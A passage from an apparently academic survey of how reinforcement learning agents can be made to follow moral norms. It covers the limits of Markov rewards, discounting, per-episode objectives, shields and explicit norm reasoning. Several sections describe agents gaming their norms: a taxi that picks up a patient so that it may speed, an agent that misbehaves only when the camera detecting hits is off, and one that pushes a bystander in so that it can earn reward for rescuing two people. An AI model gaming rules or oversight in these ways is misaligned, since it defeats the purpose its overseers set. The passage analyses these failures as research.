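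In one moral version, a robot has one meal to give away on each of two days, and Ann and Ben are both hungry. The state records only which day it is. Fairness requires that each person get one meal, in either order, so "Ann, then Ben" and "Ben, then Ann" are acceptable policies, while "Ann both days" and "Ben both days" are not.

Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the rewards on the two days. For "Ann, then Ben" to do better than "Ann both days", we need:

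$$r_1(\text{Ann}) + \gamma\, r_2(\text{Ben}) > r_1(\text{Ann}) + \gamma\, r_2(\text{Ann}) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r_2(\text{Ben}) > r_2(\text{Ann})$$

For "Ben, then Ann" to do better than "Ben both days", we need the opposite:

$$r_1(\text{Ben}) + \gamma\, r_2(\text{Ann}) > r_1(\text{Ben}) + \gamma\, r_2(\text{Ben}) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r_2(\text{Ann}) > r_2(\text{Ben})$$

With any discount factor above zero, no numbers satisfy both conditions. Whom the robot should feed on the second day depends on whom it fed on the first, but the reward for the second day can't depend on that.

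The designer could settle for one order, such as Ann first, and reward only that. A suitable reward always exists for a single deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that the designer can give +1 for the action the policy would take and −1 for any other. But a designer who can list the right action for every state hardly needs a learning agent. A fixed order can also be unfair. If Ann is away on the first day and the robot feeds Ben, the fixed order gives Ben the second meal too.

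Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a given task and environment or reports that none exists. They ran it on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. This suggests that the problem isn't limited to contrived cases, though random sets of policies may not resemble moral norms. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

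This is consistent with the Barcelona theorems, because Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues define an ethical policy as one that maximizes sums of step-by-step rewards, so a suitable reward exists by construction. In the meal example, the problem arises earlier, when the designer tries to write fair sharing as a penalty for each action.

### Helping the worst off, avoiding disasters and keeping options open

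Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use a stricter standard, under which a reward expresses a task only if it ranks all policies in the right order. They reason that agents in complex environments seldom find the best policy, so the order of the other policies affects what the agents end up doing.

They begin with rules for combining several rewards. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce such a rule only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum. Putting the worst-off person first is a moral example of a rule that isn't. Suppose a relief agency can supply two villages in three ways:

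| Plan | First village | Second village |
|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 4 |
| Y | 10 | 1 |
| Z | 1 | 10 |

Someone who cares most about the worse-off village prefers X, but no positive weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ rank X first. The total for X is $4(w_1 + w_2)$. The totals for Y and Z add up to $11(w_1 + w_2)$, so Y or Z must total at least $5.5(w_1 + w_2)$.

Skalse and Abate analyse a version of the rule that compares expected returns. If the agency tosses a coin between Y and Z, each village can expect 5.5 units. The coin toss therefore ranks above X, even though one village ends up with a single unit whichever way the coin lands.

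The theorem also covers strict rankings, which a single reward can reproduce only in trivial cases. This is compatible with ethical embedding, because ethical embedding only needs a weight that makes the right policy optimal.

Next, they consider attitudes to risk. Suppose one policy is certain to hurt one person, while another has a 1% chance of hurting 90 people one after another. The expected number of injuries is 1 for the first policy and 0.9 for the second, so an agent that minimises the expected number accepts the risk of disaster. A more cautious designer might square the number of people hurt in a run before taking the average. The scores are then 1 and 81, so the agent chooses the first policy.

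To match the squares, the penalty would have to be 1 for the first injury, 3 for the second and 5 for the third. But a Markov reward can't depend on how many people the agent has already hurt unless the state records it. Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same way, then their returns can differ only by a positive multiple and a constant:

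$$G_1 = b\,G_2 + a, \qquad b > 0$$

Squaring is not a change of this kind. The restriction can disappear in an environment where only one path leads to each state, because the state then determines the whole history.

Their last class, modal tasks, concerns what an agent could do, whether or not it does it. Their example is an instruction to stay able to return to the starting state. In a moral version, a care robot must always be able to reach its patient within a minute, even when the patient doesn't need help.

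An ordinary reward can express this in a building that the designer knows. The designer lists the places from which the robot could arrive in time and penalises it for being anywhere else. But if someone locks a door, the list may be wrong. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward can express the task in every environment, unless the task doesn't really depend on the environment.

They object that making the list requires detailed knowledge of the environment, when reinforcement learning is meant to let agents learn in environments nobody has modelled. This objection is weaker against ethical embedding, which already needs a complete model to calculate the weight. But the designer would have to update both the list and the weight whenever the building changed.

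### Later breaches count for less

Even a norm that fits into a Markov reward can change its meaning when the agent adds up the rewards. With the civility game's discount factor of 0.7, a penalty of 1 for a breach now shrinks to $0.7^4 = 0.24$ if the breach happens four steps later. Few people would say that such a delay makes hitting someone only a quarter as bad.

Many later breaches can even count for less than one immediate breach. If the agent breaks a norm on every tick from the fourth onwards, forever, the total cost is:

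$$0.7^4 + 0.7^5 + 0.7^6 + \dots = \frac{0.7^4}{1 - 0.7} \approx 0.80$$

If an agent could avoid one breach now only by committing to an endless series of later ones, the endless series would earn the higher ethical reward.

When a gain and an ethical breach come at the same time, discounting reduces both equally, so it doesn't distort the comparison between ethics and the task. It does when the gain comes first. Suppose an action earns 2 at once but makes the agent certain to hit someone four ticks later. With an ethical weight of 7.1, multiplied by 0.24 after four ticks of discounting, the total is $2 - 7.1 \times 0.24$, or about 0.30, so the action is worthwhile. If the hit came immediately, the total would be −5.1.

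Ethical embedding would correct this by raising the weight above 8.3. If the hit came 20 ticks later, the weight would have to exceed 2,500. But changing the weight would not affect how early breaches compare with later ones.

Discounting is reasonable when a run can end at random after any step, but the civility game doesn't end that way. As Skalse and Abate mention, a chance of ending at each step has the same mathematical effect as a discount factor. If a run had a 30% chance of ending after every tick, a breach planned for four ticks from now would probably never happen, so it would make sense to count it for less.

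In a task with a fixed end, the designer could discount only the individual reward. This would penalize later breaches in full, but it may give up another property of Markov rewards, which is that the best policy need not change over time. Skalse and Abate cite a result by Silviu Pitis and colleagues that the best policy may have to change when the summed rewards have different discount factors. For example, a gain that outweighs the penalty for a small breach early in a run may no longer outweigh it later, because the gain is discounted and the penalty is not.

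### Ethical on average or in every episode

An agent that maximises its expected return also ignores how its breaches are distributed across episodes. An agent that commits one breach in each of ten episodes has the same average as an agent that commits ten in one episode and none in the other nine. Without discounting, any ethical reward with a fixed penalty per breach scores the two agents equally.

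To distinguish them, a designer can apply a non-linear utility function $u$ to each episode before taking the average. Let $G$ be the list of total rewards from one episode. The two possible objectives are:

$$\underbrace{u\big(\mathbb{E}[G]\big)}_{\text{utility of the average}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[u(G)\big]}_{\text{average of the utilities}}$$

Suppose the utility $u$ is 1 for at most one breach and 0 for more. Both agents average one breach per episode, so the utility of the average is 1 for both. The average of the utilities is 1 for the steady agent and 0.9 for the other. If $u$ is a weighted sum, the two objectives are always equal, so no choice of weights can make this distinction.

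In a preprint, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, tested whether this matters in practice. Their agents played Craftax, a survival game in which a player gathers resources and develops better technology. They added three dilemmas:

- In No Killing, the agent must not kill cows, bats or snails, although they are easy food. It can farm plants instead.
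- In Sustainability, each unit of wood beyond eight in an episode is a breach.
- In Proportional Force, the agent must not kill a hostile creature that was more than five tiles away.

They compared four training methods. One subtracted 10 for every breach, and in some versions also ended the episode after the first or fourth breach. Another used a weighted sum of the game reward and the ethical reward, with five different weights. A third set a limit on the average number of breaches, with a penalty that rose while the average was above the limit and fell while it was below.

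The fourth method used a per-episode objective. If $R$ is the game reward for the episode and $v$ the number of breaches, the utility with a budget of $k$ breaches is:

$$u(R, v) = \sigma\big(12\,(k + 0.5 - v)\big)\,R - v, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The function $\sigma$ multiplies the game reward by almost 1 while the agent stays within its budget and by almost 0 once the agent exceeds that budget. With a budget of one breach and a game reward of 34, the utility is about 33 after one breach and −2 after two.

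Singh and colleagues did 183 training runs, with three random seeds for each setting, then tested every agent in an environment that counted breaches but didn't penalise them. The four methods were indistinguishable in average reward and average breaches. In No Killing, an agent trained without any ethical reward scored 37, and agents that complied strictly scored about 16% less with each method.

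Differences appeared when they compared agents with similar game rewards and looked at individual episodes. These are the results for No Killing, from about 2,400 episodes per agent:

| Training method | Average game reward | Episodes with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode objective, budget of one kill | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Constraint on the average, limit of 0.5 kills | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
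| Weighted sum, ethical weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The large gap between the first and last rows is due partly to how the kills were distributed and partly to the weighted-sum agent killing about 75% more often per step. The agent with a constraint on the average is a better comparison for the per-episode agent, because the two had similar game rewards and rates of killing. Their rates of bad episodes differed by about nine in a thousand.

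The per-episode agent also observed its running totals of game reward and ethical penalties. To check whether this explained its advantage, Singh and colleagues gave the same totals to agents trained on a weighted sum, an objective that doesn't use them. The totals made little difference. One of these agents averaged 1.12 kills in its worst episodes, compared with 1.18 for an ordinary weighted-sum agent with a similar game reward.

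The differences in Sustainability are larger but less reliable. With a game reward of about 34.5, the per-episode agent had more than one breach in 10% of episodes, compared with 55% for the agent with a constraint on the average. In the worst tenth of episodes, the per-episode agent averaged 1.14 breaches and the other agent averaged 3.73. The figures for the per-episode agent are hard to reconcile, because if a tenth of its episodes had two or more breaches, the worst tenth should average at least 2. Averaging over separately trained agents might explain this, since one seed collapsed. A strong ethical weight also gave a better average reward and fewer breaches on average than the other methods, and the per-episode agents had little incentive to use their budget.

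Proportional Force provided little evidence, because even the agent without an ethical reward almost never attacked from a distance. The evidence therefore comes from two dilemmas in one game, with three seeds each.

Singh and colleagues argue for judging each episode separately because good conduct in one episode doesn't undo harm in another. But good conduct doesn't undo earlier harm in the same episode either, and staying within a budget doesn't undo a killing. For No Killing, this reasoning supports a budget of zero. A limit per episode makes more sense when the harm grows faster than the number of breaches. For example, a forest may recover from losing a few trees each year but not from losing them all at once.

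### Adding memory to the state

The main reply to these results is that the designer can add memory to the state. If the state on the second day records who ate on the first, a penalty for feeding the same person twice solves the meal problem. If the state also counts injuries and breaches, the designer can raise the penalty with each injury and limit the number of breaches per episode.

Bowling and colleagues show how far this reply goes. If preferences satisfy the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, every history $h$ has a utility, and the reward for a step $t$ can be the amount that it adds:

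$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

When the agent adds up these rewards, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving only the utility of the whole history minus the utility of the empty history. So if the agent remembers its whole history, the designer no longer needs the fifth axiom, which ruled out the duty to help after a hit.

Singh and colleagues used the same construction, but with running totals instead of complete histories. Suppose an agent with a budget of one kill has collected a game reward of 20 and killed once. Its utility so far is about 19. A second kill reduces this to about −2, so the agent immediately receives a reward of about −21. When the rewards are added up, the intermediate utilities cancel exactly only without discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, the No Killing agents scored about 3 points lower.

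Remembering everything is rarely practical. In the civility game, an agent with six actions has about 3.7 quadrillion possible action sequences over 20 ticks. Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on whole histories are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of histories grows so quickly with their length.

A designer can instead store a summary, but even summaries add many states for an agent that learns from a table. A counter from 0 to 10 multiplies the number of states by 11, and three such counters multiply it by 1,331. The extra states also make the convex hull take longer to compute. A neural network can take a few extra numbers as input with little extra computation, but it lacks the convergence guarantee of a table.

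To choose a summary, the designer must also know which past events matter. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) describes a home care robot that should observe several customs. Breakfast follows the shower on most days, and medication follows breakfast every day except fasting days. To follow the first custom, the robot must remember previous days, so its memory can't be cleared every night.

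Rewards can't express some norms even if the agent remembers its entire history. A reward gives every history a number, so it can't represent two values as incomparable. It also can't rank one value strictly above another across all gambles, because such a ranking violates continuity. Modal norms concern what the agent could do next, which a record of the past doesn't determine. The agent would need a model of its environment or a sensor that detects, for example, whether the door to the patient's room is locked.

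Whether step-by-step rewards can encode a norm about fair chances depends on how the robot randomises. Suppose two patients have equal claims to a single dose of medicine, and the designer wants the robot to toss a coin. If the robot only randomises internally, its expected reward is the average of the rewards for treating each patient, which can't be higher than both. But if the coin toss is an action that the state records, the designer can reward the robot for tossing the coin before giving the dose.

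Makarova and Abbas also write that giving utilities to whole histories might require unlimited memory, and that the designer needs a criterion for which histories deserve which utility. Stating that criterion requires a logical description of the norm. Once the designer has that description, they argue, the utility seems unnecessary for saying what the agent ought to do. The reward is still useful, because an agent that learns from rewards needs a number at each step, but the designer is then using it to express a norm already stated in another form.

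## Keeping norms outside the reward

A designer who has stated a norm in logic can leave it in that form and use the reward only for the task. A separate component holds the norms and restricts, redirects or retrains the learner. People can read and change the norms, which is hard to do with a table of estimated returns.

### Why a reward inferred from behaviour is not a norm

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, argue for explicit norms and against relying on inverse reinforcement learning to give machines human values. They argue that copying good behaviour would not be enough, because people also ask one another what they intended, why, which norm they were following, and what they would have done if things had been different.

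A reward inferred from watching people queue doesn't contain the reasons a robot could give for standing in a queue, such as that it is waiting for a ticket or that this is how a queue works. It also contains no rule that an engineer could look up and correct if the robot makes a mistake. Behaviour can also hide a shared norm. If one person calls a nurse for someone in pain and another rushes over to hold their hand, both follow the norm of attending to people in pain, but an observer who looks only at actions sees two conflicting examples.

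Inferring rewards from behavior is also a problem when the behavior is bad. In the paper's shop example, an agent can buy a trinket for 30 dollars that is worth 60 to it, or walk out with it and risk a penalty of 100. Buying gains 30, and stealing gains $60 - 100p$, where $p$ is the chance of being caught. Stealing gains more whenever $p$ is below 30%, and a system that infers its rewards from agents who steal will learn to steal. A system that inferred explicit norms from the same agents would also learn bad norms, but a person could read those norms and reject them.

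*Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) tested the argument on a simulated care robot. At each step, the robot should give care only if the patient's last signal was consent. The state records whether the robot gave care on the previous step and whether the patient has just given or withdrawn consent. Each signal has a 10% chance of arriving on any step. The researchers produced 30 correct demonstrations of 30 steps each, inferred a reward from them and derived a policy from that reward. In all 500 trials, the resulting robot did the wrong thing on 30% to 70% of its steps.

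Kasenberg and colleagues attribute this to missing memory, because the state doesn't record what the patient currently wants. But the state contains enough memory for a robot to comply perfectly by repeating its last action until a new signal arrives. The inferred reward can't teach this behavior because it assigns one number to each of the six states. The robot's action affects only whether the next state records care, in the same way from every state, so under any such reward the same action is best everywhere. A robot that always gives care or never does will be wrong about half the time. A reward for pairs of states and actions could teach the robot to comply.

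That shortcut works only because the robot's last action happens to reveal the patient's wishes. If the robot had to take a step to fetch a towel, its last action would no longer reveal them. A designer could add the patient's wishes to the state, but Kasenberg and colleagues reply that anyone who knows which past events a norm depends on almost knows the norm already.

Their alternative, norm inference, searches for a formula in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "until". The consent norm becomes "after consent, give care at every step until the patient withdraws consent", and after a withdrawal, "withhold care at every step until the patient consents again". Software can turn such a formula into an automaton, a simple machine that changes state as events occur. The formula thus determines what the agent must remember, which for this norm is only whether the patient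 last gave or withdrew consent.

A good candidate formula is short, and the demonstrations violate it much less than random behaviour does. The comparison with random behaviour rules out empty norms such as "give care or don't", which everyone satisfies. To measure a violation, the method finds the smallest discounted set of time steps $N$ that someone could delete so that the remaining steps $s_0, s_1, \dots$ satisfy the norm:

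$$\text{Viol}(s_0, s_1, \dots) = \min_{N} \sum_{t \in N} \gamma^t$$

This measure has some of the faults of an ethical reward. It counts every deleted step equally, whether the robot withheld a blanket or a painkiller, except that the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later violations count for less. The method also needs a list of facts such as "the patient gave consent", which Kasenberg and colleagues concede may not be available in practice.

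### Switching between two policies

In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) train one policy for the task and another for the norms, and a third component chooses between them at each step. They train the task policy by ordinary reinforcement learning on the Pac-Man score, and the norm policy on a reward inferred from demonstrations of acceptable play.

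The third component is a contextual bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly picks one of a few options based on the current situation and learns from the payoff. For each policy, it keeps an estimate of how the payoff depends on features of the situation, and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. At each step it draws a plausible value for each policy at random and picks the policy with the higher value, so it still tries a policy that it knows little about. The payoff is a weighted mix:

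$$\lambda \times (\text{keeping to the constraints}) + (1 - \lambda) \times (\text{game reward})$$

The constrained policy alone would be safer, but the demonstrators may show what to avoid without showing how to play well. They may also leave out parts of the environment that are dangerous or tedious to demonstrate.

In the experiments, Pac-Man could do well without eating ghosts. When the researchers changed the balance between the two objectives, the agent ate ghosts and collected more points. The weight $\lambda$ therefore works much like an ethical weight, and a large enough gain in points can still outweigh the norm.

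An observer can see at every step which policy is in control. This helps to explain the agent's actions, but the constrained policy is based on inferred rewards, so knowing that it was in control doesn't reveal which norm it was following.

Knoks and Slavkovik object that these inferred rewards mix moral and task considerations. The demonstrators were playing the game while avoiding ghosts, so the inferred rewards also cover eating dots, clearing the maze and staying alive. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that the design contains no moral reward function, so there is no principled basis for describing the constrained policy or anything Pac-Man does under it as moral.

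Players avoid a dangerous ghost to survive and spare a harmless one because of the norm, but the inferred reward doesn't separate the two motives. A designer who knew the scoring rules could hold them fixed and infer a reward only from the behavior those rules don't explain. That reward would be closer to a moral one, although it would also reflect the demonstrators' mistakes.

### Blocking forbidden actions

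A shield is a program that prevents a learner from taking actions that would violate a rule. The designer writes the rule in temporal logic and supplies a simplified model of the environment. Software then works out which actions could lead to a violation. It has to look ahead, because a car that starts braking one cell before a pedestrian can't stop in time, so the shield must keep the car from accelerating when it is further away.

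*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) presents an algorithm that builds shields automatically. In all its experiments, shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones, and in most they learned better. The shield works with any learning algorithm because it depends only on the rule, the model, and what the agent observes and does. If the model is right, the shield also prevents the agent from breaking the rule during training, which the guarantee for ethical embedding doesn't cover.

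A shield can also handle some norms about what an agent could do, such as the care robot's duty to stay within a minute of its patient. The designer states this duty once, and software uses a map of the building to calculate which moves would take the robot too far away. If someone locks a door, only the map has to change.

The method's main drawback, according to the paper, is that it needs a model of which actions are unsafe, and when. A shield also can't make an agent rescue someone who has fallen into a river, though it can stop the agent from pushing someone in. (Computer scientists call "something bad never happens" a safety property and "something good eventually happens" a liveness property.) If a shield blocked every action except the next step of a rescue, it would have to contain the whole rescue plan, and the agent would have nothing left to learn.

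Shields have the same problem with risk as strict rankings. When every action has some chance of causing harm, a shield that permits only actions with no risk of harm blocks all of them, so the designer has to choose an acceptable probability of harm. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) studies this case.

### Searching only among policies that satisfy the norm

The method of Makarova and Abbas takes a reward for the agent's mission, a complete model of the environment and a norm with a probability in it. One of their test norms requires a robot to reach a goal without entering a hazard first, with a probability of at least 85%. The algorithm works as follows:

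1. Find a policy that satisfies the norm.
2. Go to a state and calculate, for each action there, the probability of satisfying the norm afterwards.
3. Discard the actions for which this probability is too low, and switch to the best remaining action if that increases the mission reward.
4. Repeat for the other states until a full round brings no change.

Makarova and Abbas prove that the resulting policy always satisfies the norm and cannot be improved by any permitted change in a single state. A better policy may still exist, but reaching it would require changes in several states at once.

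Their tests used two small environments. In one with four states, the algorithm found the best permitted policy for both norms they tried. In a grid with six states, where the robot had to reach a target with a probability of at least 30%, it stopped at a policy with a value of 26.03, although the best had a value of 78.71. One reason may be that the algorithm checks the probability of reaching the target from each state along the way, while the norm sets a minimum only for the starting state. Under the best policy, that probability is 50% from the starting state but zero from three of the six states.

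Random changes to the policy sometimes helped the algorithm escape. With the best setting, it found the optimal policy for the hazard norm in 42 of 100 runs.

Makarova and Abbas put ethics before the mission, much as the Barcelona definition of an ethical-optimal policy does. In the logic they use, an agent ought to bring about whatever results from maximising some ethical reward. Their algorithm therefore searches among the policies that maximise this reward for the one that best serves the mission, and nobody has to write the ethical reward down.

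Someone has to choose the probability threshold. Makarova and Abbas note that engineers often base such thresholds on studies of how often components fail. Failure rates can show what a robot can achieve, but not how much risk to a bystander is acceptable. The method also doesn't yet handle conflicts between norms.

### Restraining bolts and artificial advisers

An agent's designer and the authority that regulates it may be different parties who observe different things. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018) study this case in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, where they call the regulating component a "restraining bolt", a term from science fiction. The agent learns from one set of features, and the authority writes its requirements in temporal logic over another. They show that, under general circumstances, the agent can still learn to conform to the requirements as far as possible.

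A delivery robot might observe only its position and battery level, while the hospital's system records which wards have quiet hours. The usual way to train an agent on a requirement that extends over time is to turn the requirement into an automaton, add the automaton's state to the agent's own, and reward the agent when it meets the requirement. This supplies the memory that the norm needs, but someone still has to set the size of the reward. Training an agent to follow a norm "as far as possible" also gives a weaker guarantee than a shield, because an agent that learns from rewards can still break the norm.

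Benoît Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, is about how to decide when a norm applies. Alcaraz names the agent after Pinocchio, who in this reading does anything for a reward and needs Jiminy Cricket as an external conscience. Software advisers represent stakeholders such as the user, the manufacturer or law enforcement. They argue about whether a norm applies in the current situation, and their arguments can defeat one another.

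For example, the argument "there is a patient on board" defeats a norm against speeding, but "the patient is in no danger" defeats that argument and restores the norm. A symbolic program determines which arguments remain undefeated. The learner then trains under the advisers' supervision and chooses its actions by a form of lexicographic selection. This method handles exceptions much as Neufeld's theorem prover does, but lets several parties contribute reasons.

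Writing all these arguments by hand would be slow, and Alcaraz expects exceptions to exceptions to be especially hard to find. His thesis therefore includes an algorithm that extracts the arguments from data.

It also identifies a problem he calls norm avoidance, in which an agent games the norms much as it might game a reward. For example, a taxi that may speed when it carries a patient could save time by picking one up on its way to another customer. It breaks no norm, because it has made the exception apply. Alcaraz's test settings vary whether the agent itself or something else defeats the norm, whether a fully compliant route to the goal exists, and whether the agent has a second goal that would defeat the norm anyway. The last condition matters because a taxi ordered to collect a patient isn't avoiding the norm, even if it takes exactly the same route.

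### Deriving obligations from reasons

Lisa Dargasz's master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, gives an agent a set of reasons from which it derives its obligations. The agent delivers parcels across a narrow bridge. It may meet people on the bridge, whom it could push into the river, and people in the water, who will drown unless it rescues them.

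The agent's moral knowledge consists of default rules, which hold unless a stronger rule overrides them. The thesis bases them on the philosopher John Horty's account of reasons:

- If someone is in the water, rescue them.
- If someone is on the bridge, don't push them in.

A ranking of the rules determines which one the agent follows when it can't follow both. A reasoning unit identifies the obligations that apply and assigns each to a suitable component. A shield can enforce the prohibition on pushing, while the rescue needs a separate policy that the agent learns with a neural network. When no rescue is due, the agent continues its delivery.

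The agent learns these rules from a moral judge, such as a group of people with a stake in the system. If the agent ignores someone in the water, the judge tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the agent adds that rule. It learns which rule takes priority from the same kind of feedback. This feedback includes a reason, whereas a penalty only indicates that something was wrong with the action. The agent can then apply the rule wherever the same fact holds.

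Ranking individual reasons also answers Knoks and Slavkovik's objection to a fixed ranking of values. In their dinner example, saving the drowning child can outrank the promise without children's welfare outranking promises in general.

In Dargasz's initial tests, the agent learned its reasons from feedback and acted on the obligations it derived. She also compared it with an agent trained by ethical embedding and considers the results promising. But the judge in these tests was a rule-following program. The tests therefore show that the agent can learn from a consistent judge, but not how it would handle feedback from people who disagree or change their minds. Ten rules can produce up to 45 pairwise conflicts, and the judge can give feedback only on those that come up.

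Dargasz also discusses a weakness, which is that the agent ignores consequences and their probabilities. An agent that has learned to rank rescuing above not pushing would push a bystander off the bridge if that were the only way to reach someone in the water, even if it had little chance of saving either of them. She suggests ranking reasons by expected outcomes. That might fix this case, but it would again use numbers to trade one person's safety against another's.

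### What still depends on rewards and on people

Explicit rules can express some things that a sum of step-by-step rewards can't, such as a duty that arises from breaching another duty (if the system remembers the breach) or two duties with no ranking between them. The agent still has to do something when two unranked duties conflict, so the designer needs to add a rule for that case, such as asking a person.

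Duties to act still require training with rewards, and Dargasz leaves finding a suitable reward function for each obligation to future work. Suppose the rescue policy earns a reward of 1 for every person it pulls out of the river. While the shield is active, the agent can't push people in to rescue them afterwards, so separating the prohibition from the duty avoids a problem that a single ethical reward would have. But if the duty to rescue outranks the prohibition, the shield has to let the agent push someone when there is no other way through. If the shield simply switches off during a rescue, the agent can earn 2 instead of 1 by pushing a bystander in and saving both people. To prevent this, the shield must check whether another route exists, which again requires a model of the environment.

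The norm component also depends on what the system can recognise. A rule about people in the water has no effect if the camera system misidentifies a swimmer as a log. Somebody has to define conditions such as "in danger" or "consent", or train a detector for them, as with hitting in the civility game. Those definitions involve moral judgement, as do the rules themselves.

People also have to supply the norms and decide their order. In the designs above, these come from demonstrators, a regulator, the stakeholders behind the advisers, or a judge. Choosing the judge matters as much as choosing an ethical weight did. An explicit list lets others see whose priorities it contains and dispute them.

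Even a complete list of rules may miss their purpose. Arnold and Scheutz write in *Understanding the spirit of a norm* that no proposal for norm-following machines, whether based on logic or data, has yet dealt with the spirit of a norm. A hospital that bans dogs from its wards probably doesn't mean to exclude guide dogs, and most visitors understand this without a written exception. A shield built from the rule alone would turn the guide dog away. The taxi that picks up a patient in order to speed has the opposite fault, because it uses the rule's wording to get around its purpose. Once engineers notice these problems, they can add an exception for guide dogs and close the taxi's loophole, but until then the system applies the rules as written.

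## Whether following an ethical reward is acting for moral reasons

A visitor who lets a guide dog past a "no dogs" sign has understood what the sign is for. Whether an agent trained on an ethical reward can have anything comparable depends on what it means to internalise a norm. When Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues wrote in 2020 that their agents had internalised civility, the word could have meant any of these:

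- **Trained conformity:** the agent does what the norm requires in the environment where it learned.
- **Lasting conformity:** it goes on doing so when the incentives or the situation change.
- **Responsiveness to moral reasons:** it acts as it does because of the features that make the act right, such as the fact that someone would otherwise get hurt.

The measurements in the civility game show that the agents learned to conform. Experiments can test whether that conformity lasts, but even lasting conformity wouldn't show that the agents respond to moral reasons. Someone who avoids cheating out of fear of hell may conform everywhere without caring about the people they deal with. Conformity can also fail in someone who does care, as when a kind person gives in under pressure.

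### Kant's shopkeeper

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone, even a child, the same price because it is good for business. Kant says the shopkeeper acts in conformity with duty but not from duty, so his honesty has no moral worth.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues seem to create such a shopkeeper on purpose by making ethical behaviour "in the best interest of the agent". They describe the agent as free to behave ethically or not, but this means only that the environment doesn't block any action. To support this design, they cite the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who holds that people's moral behaviour rests on rules of thumb suited to their surroundings rather than on maximising an ethical utility function.

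A town that wants honest shops has good reason to make honesty profitable. Kant's argument counts only against giving the shopkeeper moral credit, not against the town's policy.

Barbara Herman, in *On the Value of Acting from the Motive of Duty* (1981), faults the profit motive for being unreliable, because it leads to honest acts only when honesty happens to be profitable. Ethical embedding removes this luck as long as the environment stays the same, since the completeness theorem guarantees that every optimal policy is ethical. But the designer made reward and right conduct coincide, so much of the credit belongs to the designer, just as inspectors who catch every cheat in town deserve much of the credit for the shopkeepers' reliable honesty.

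A defender could also deny that the ethical reward is a payment. The shopkeeper profits from honesty only through his customers' reactions, while the penalty in the civility game comes with the hit itself. Perhaps the penalty represents how bad it is to hit someone, and an agent that minimises it is avoiding hits rather than fines. The mathematics is the same under both descriptions, so we can tell them apart only in cases where the penalty occurs without the harm, or the harm without the penalty.

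Suppose a camera detects hits, but it is switched off on some days and the agent can see when it is off. On those days, shoving the rubbish away regardless earns a total of 4.67, while using the bin, which still earns praise, totals 2.29 at a weight of 7.1. The optimal policy is therefore to shove when the camera is off, so this reward teaches the agent to avoid recorded hits. A weight above 17 would make binning optimal again, but only by increasing the praise for it, since nothing triggers the penalty while the camera is off.

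*Expected Utilitarianism* (Roff, 2020) compares a reinforcement learner to a hedonistic act utilitarian, who judges each act by the pleasure it produces. Both decide which act is right by trying to maximise a signal that isn't itself moral. The comparison is weaker on what is maximised, because a utilitarian counts everyone's pleasure equally, while the agent adds up only its own rewards, which a designer can use to punish a breach of duty whatever its consequences. Roff also points out that the goal remains external to the agent, which can't change it. That matters more for internalisation, because holding a norm as one's own usually includes being able to question it.

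### Excluding a consideration or outbidding it

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described another way in which norms differ from incentives. Ordinary reasons count for or against an act, and what one should do depends on which side is weightier. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), Raz argued that there are also exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons.

In one of Raz's examples, Colin has promised his wife that he will consider only their son's interests when making decisions about the boy's education. Sending him to a fee-paying school would prevent Colin from giving up his job to write a book. The promise requires Colin to leave the book out of the decision. If it only added weight to the son's side, a sufficiently important book could still outweigh it. Raz held that mandatory norms generally work this way.

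An agent that maximises a weighted sum of ethical and individual rewards still considers self-interest in its decisions. When it chooses whether to throw rubbish at someone, the time saved counts in full, but the ethical part of the reward outweighs it. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues require both weights to be positive so that the agent takes both objectives into account.

A strict ranking comes closer to exclusion, because no amount of time saved can justify an ethically worse act. But the individual reward still breaks ties. A judge must ignore her friendship with one of the parties even if both verdicts are equally well supported. Under a lexicographic order with friendship at the bottom, she would favour her friend whenever the verdicts tied. A shield removes actions rather than excluding considerations, so the agent chooses among the remaining actions on the same grounds as before.

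The difference between excluding and weighing may be smaller than Raz thought. The legal philosopher Stephen Perry proposed that we can have reasons to give other reasons more or less weight than we otherwise would, and that excluding a reason means giving it zero weight. In a learning agent, excluding self-interest would then mean setting the weight of the individual reward to zero for certain decisions, rather than raising the weight of the ethical reward.

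To ignore self-interest in one decision, the agent needs an estimate that leaves out its future individual rewards as well as the immediate one. Setting the individual reward to zero for a single step would not be enough. Most of the gain from a shortcut comes later, when the agent reaches its goal early, and the learning algorithm carries that gain back into its estimate for the earlier step.

### One merged value or two separate ones

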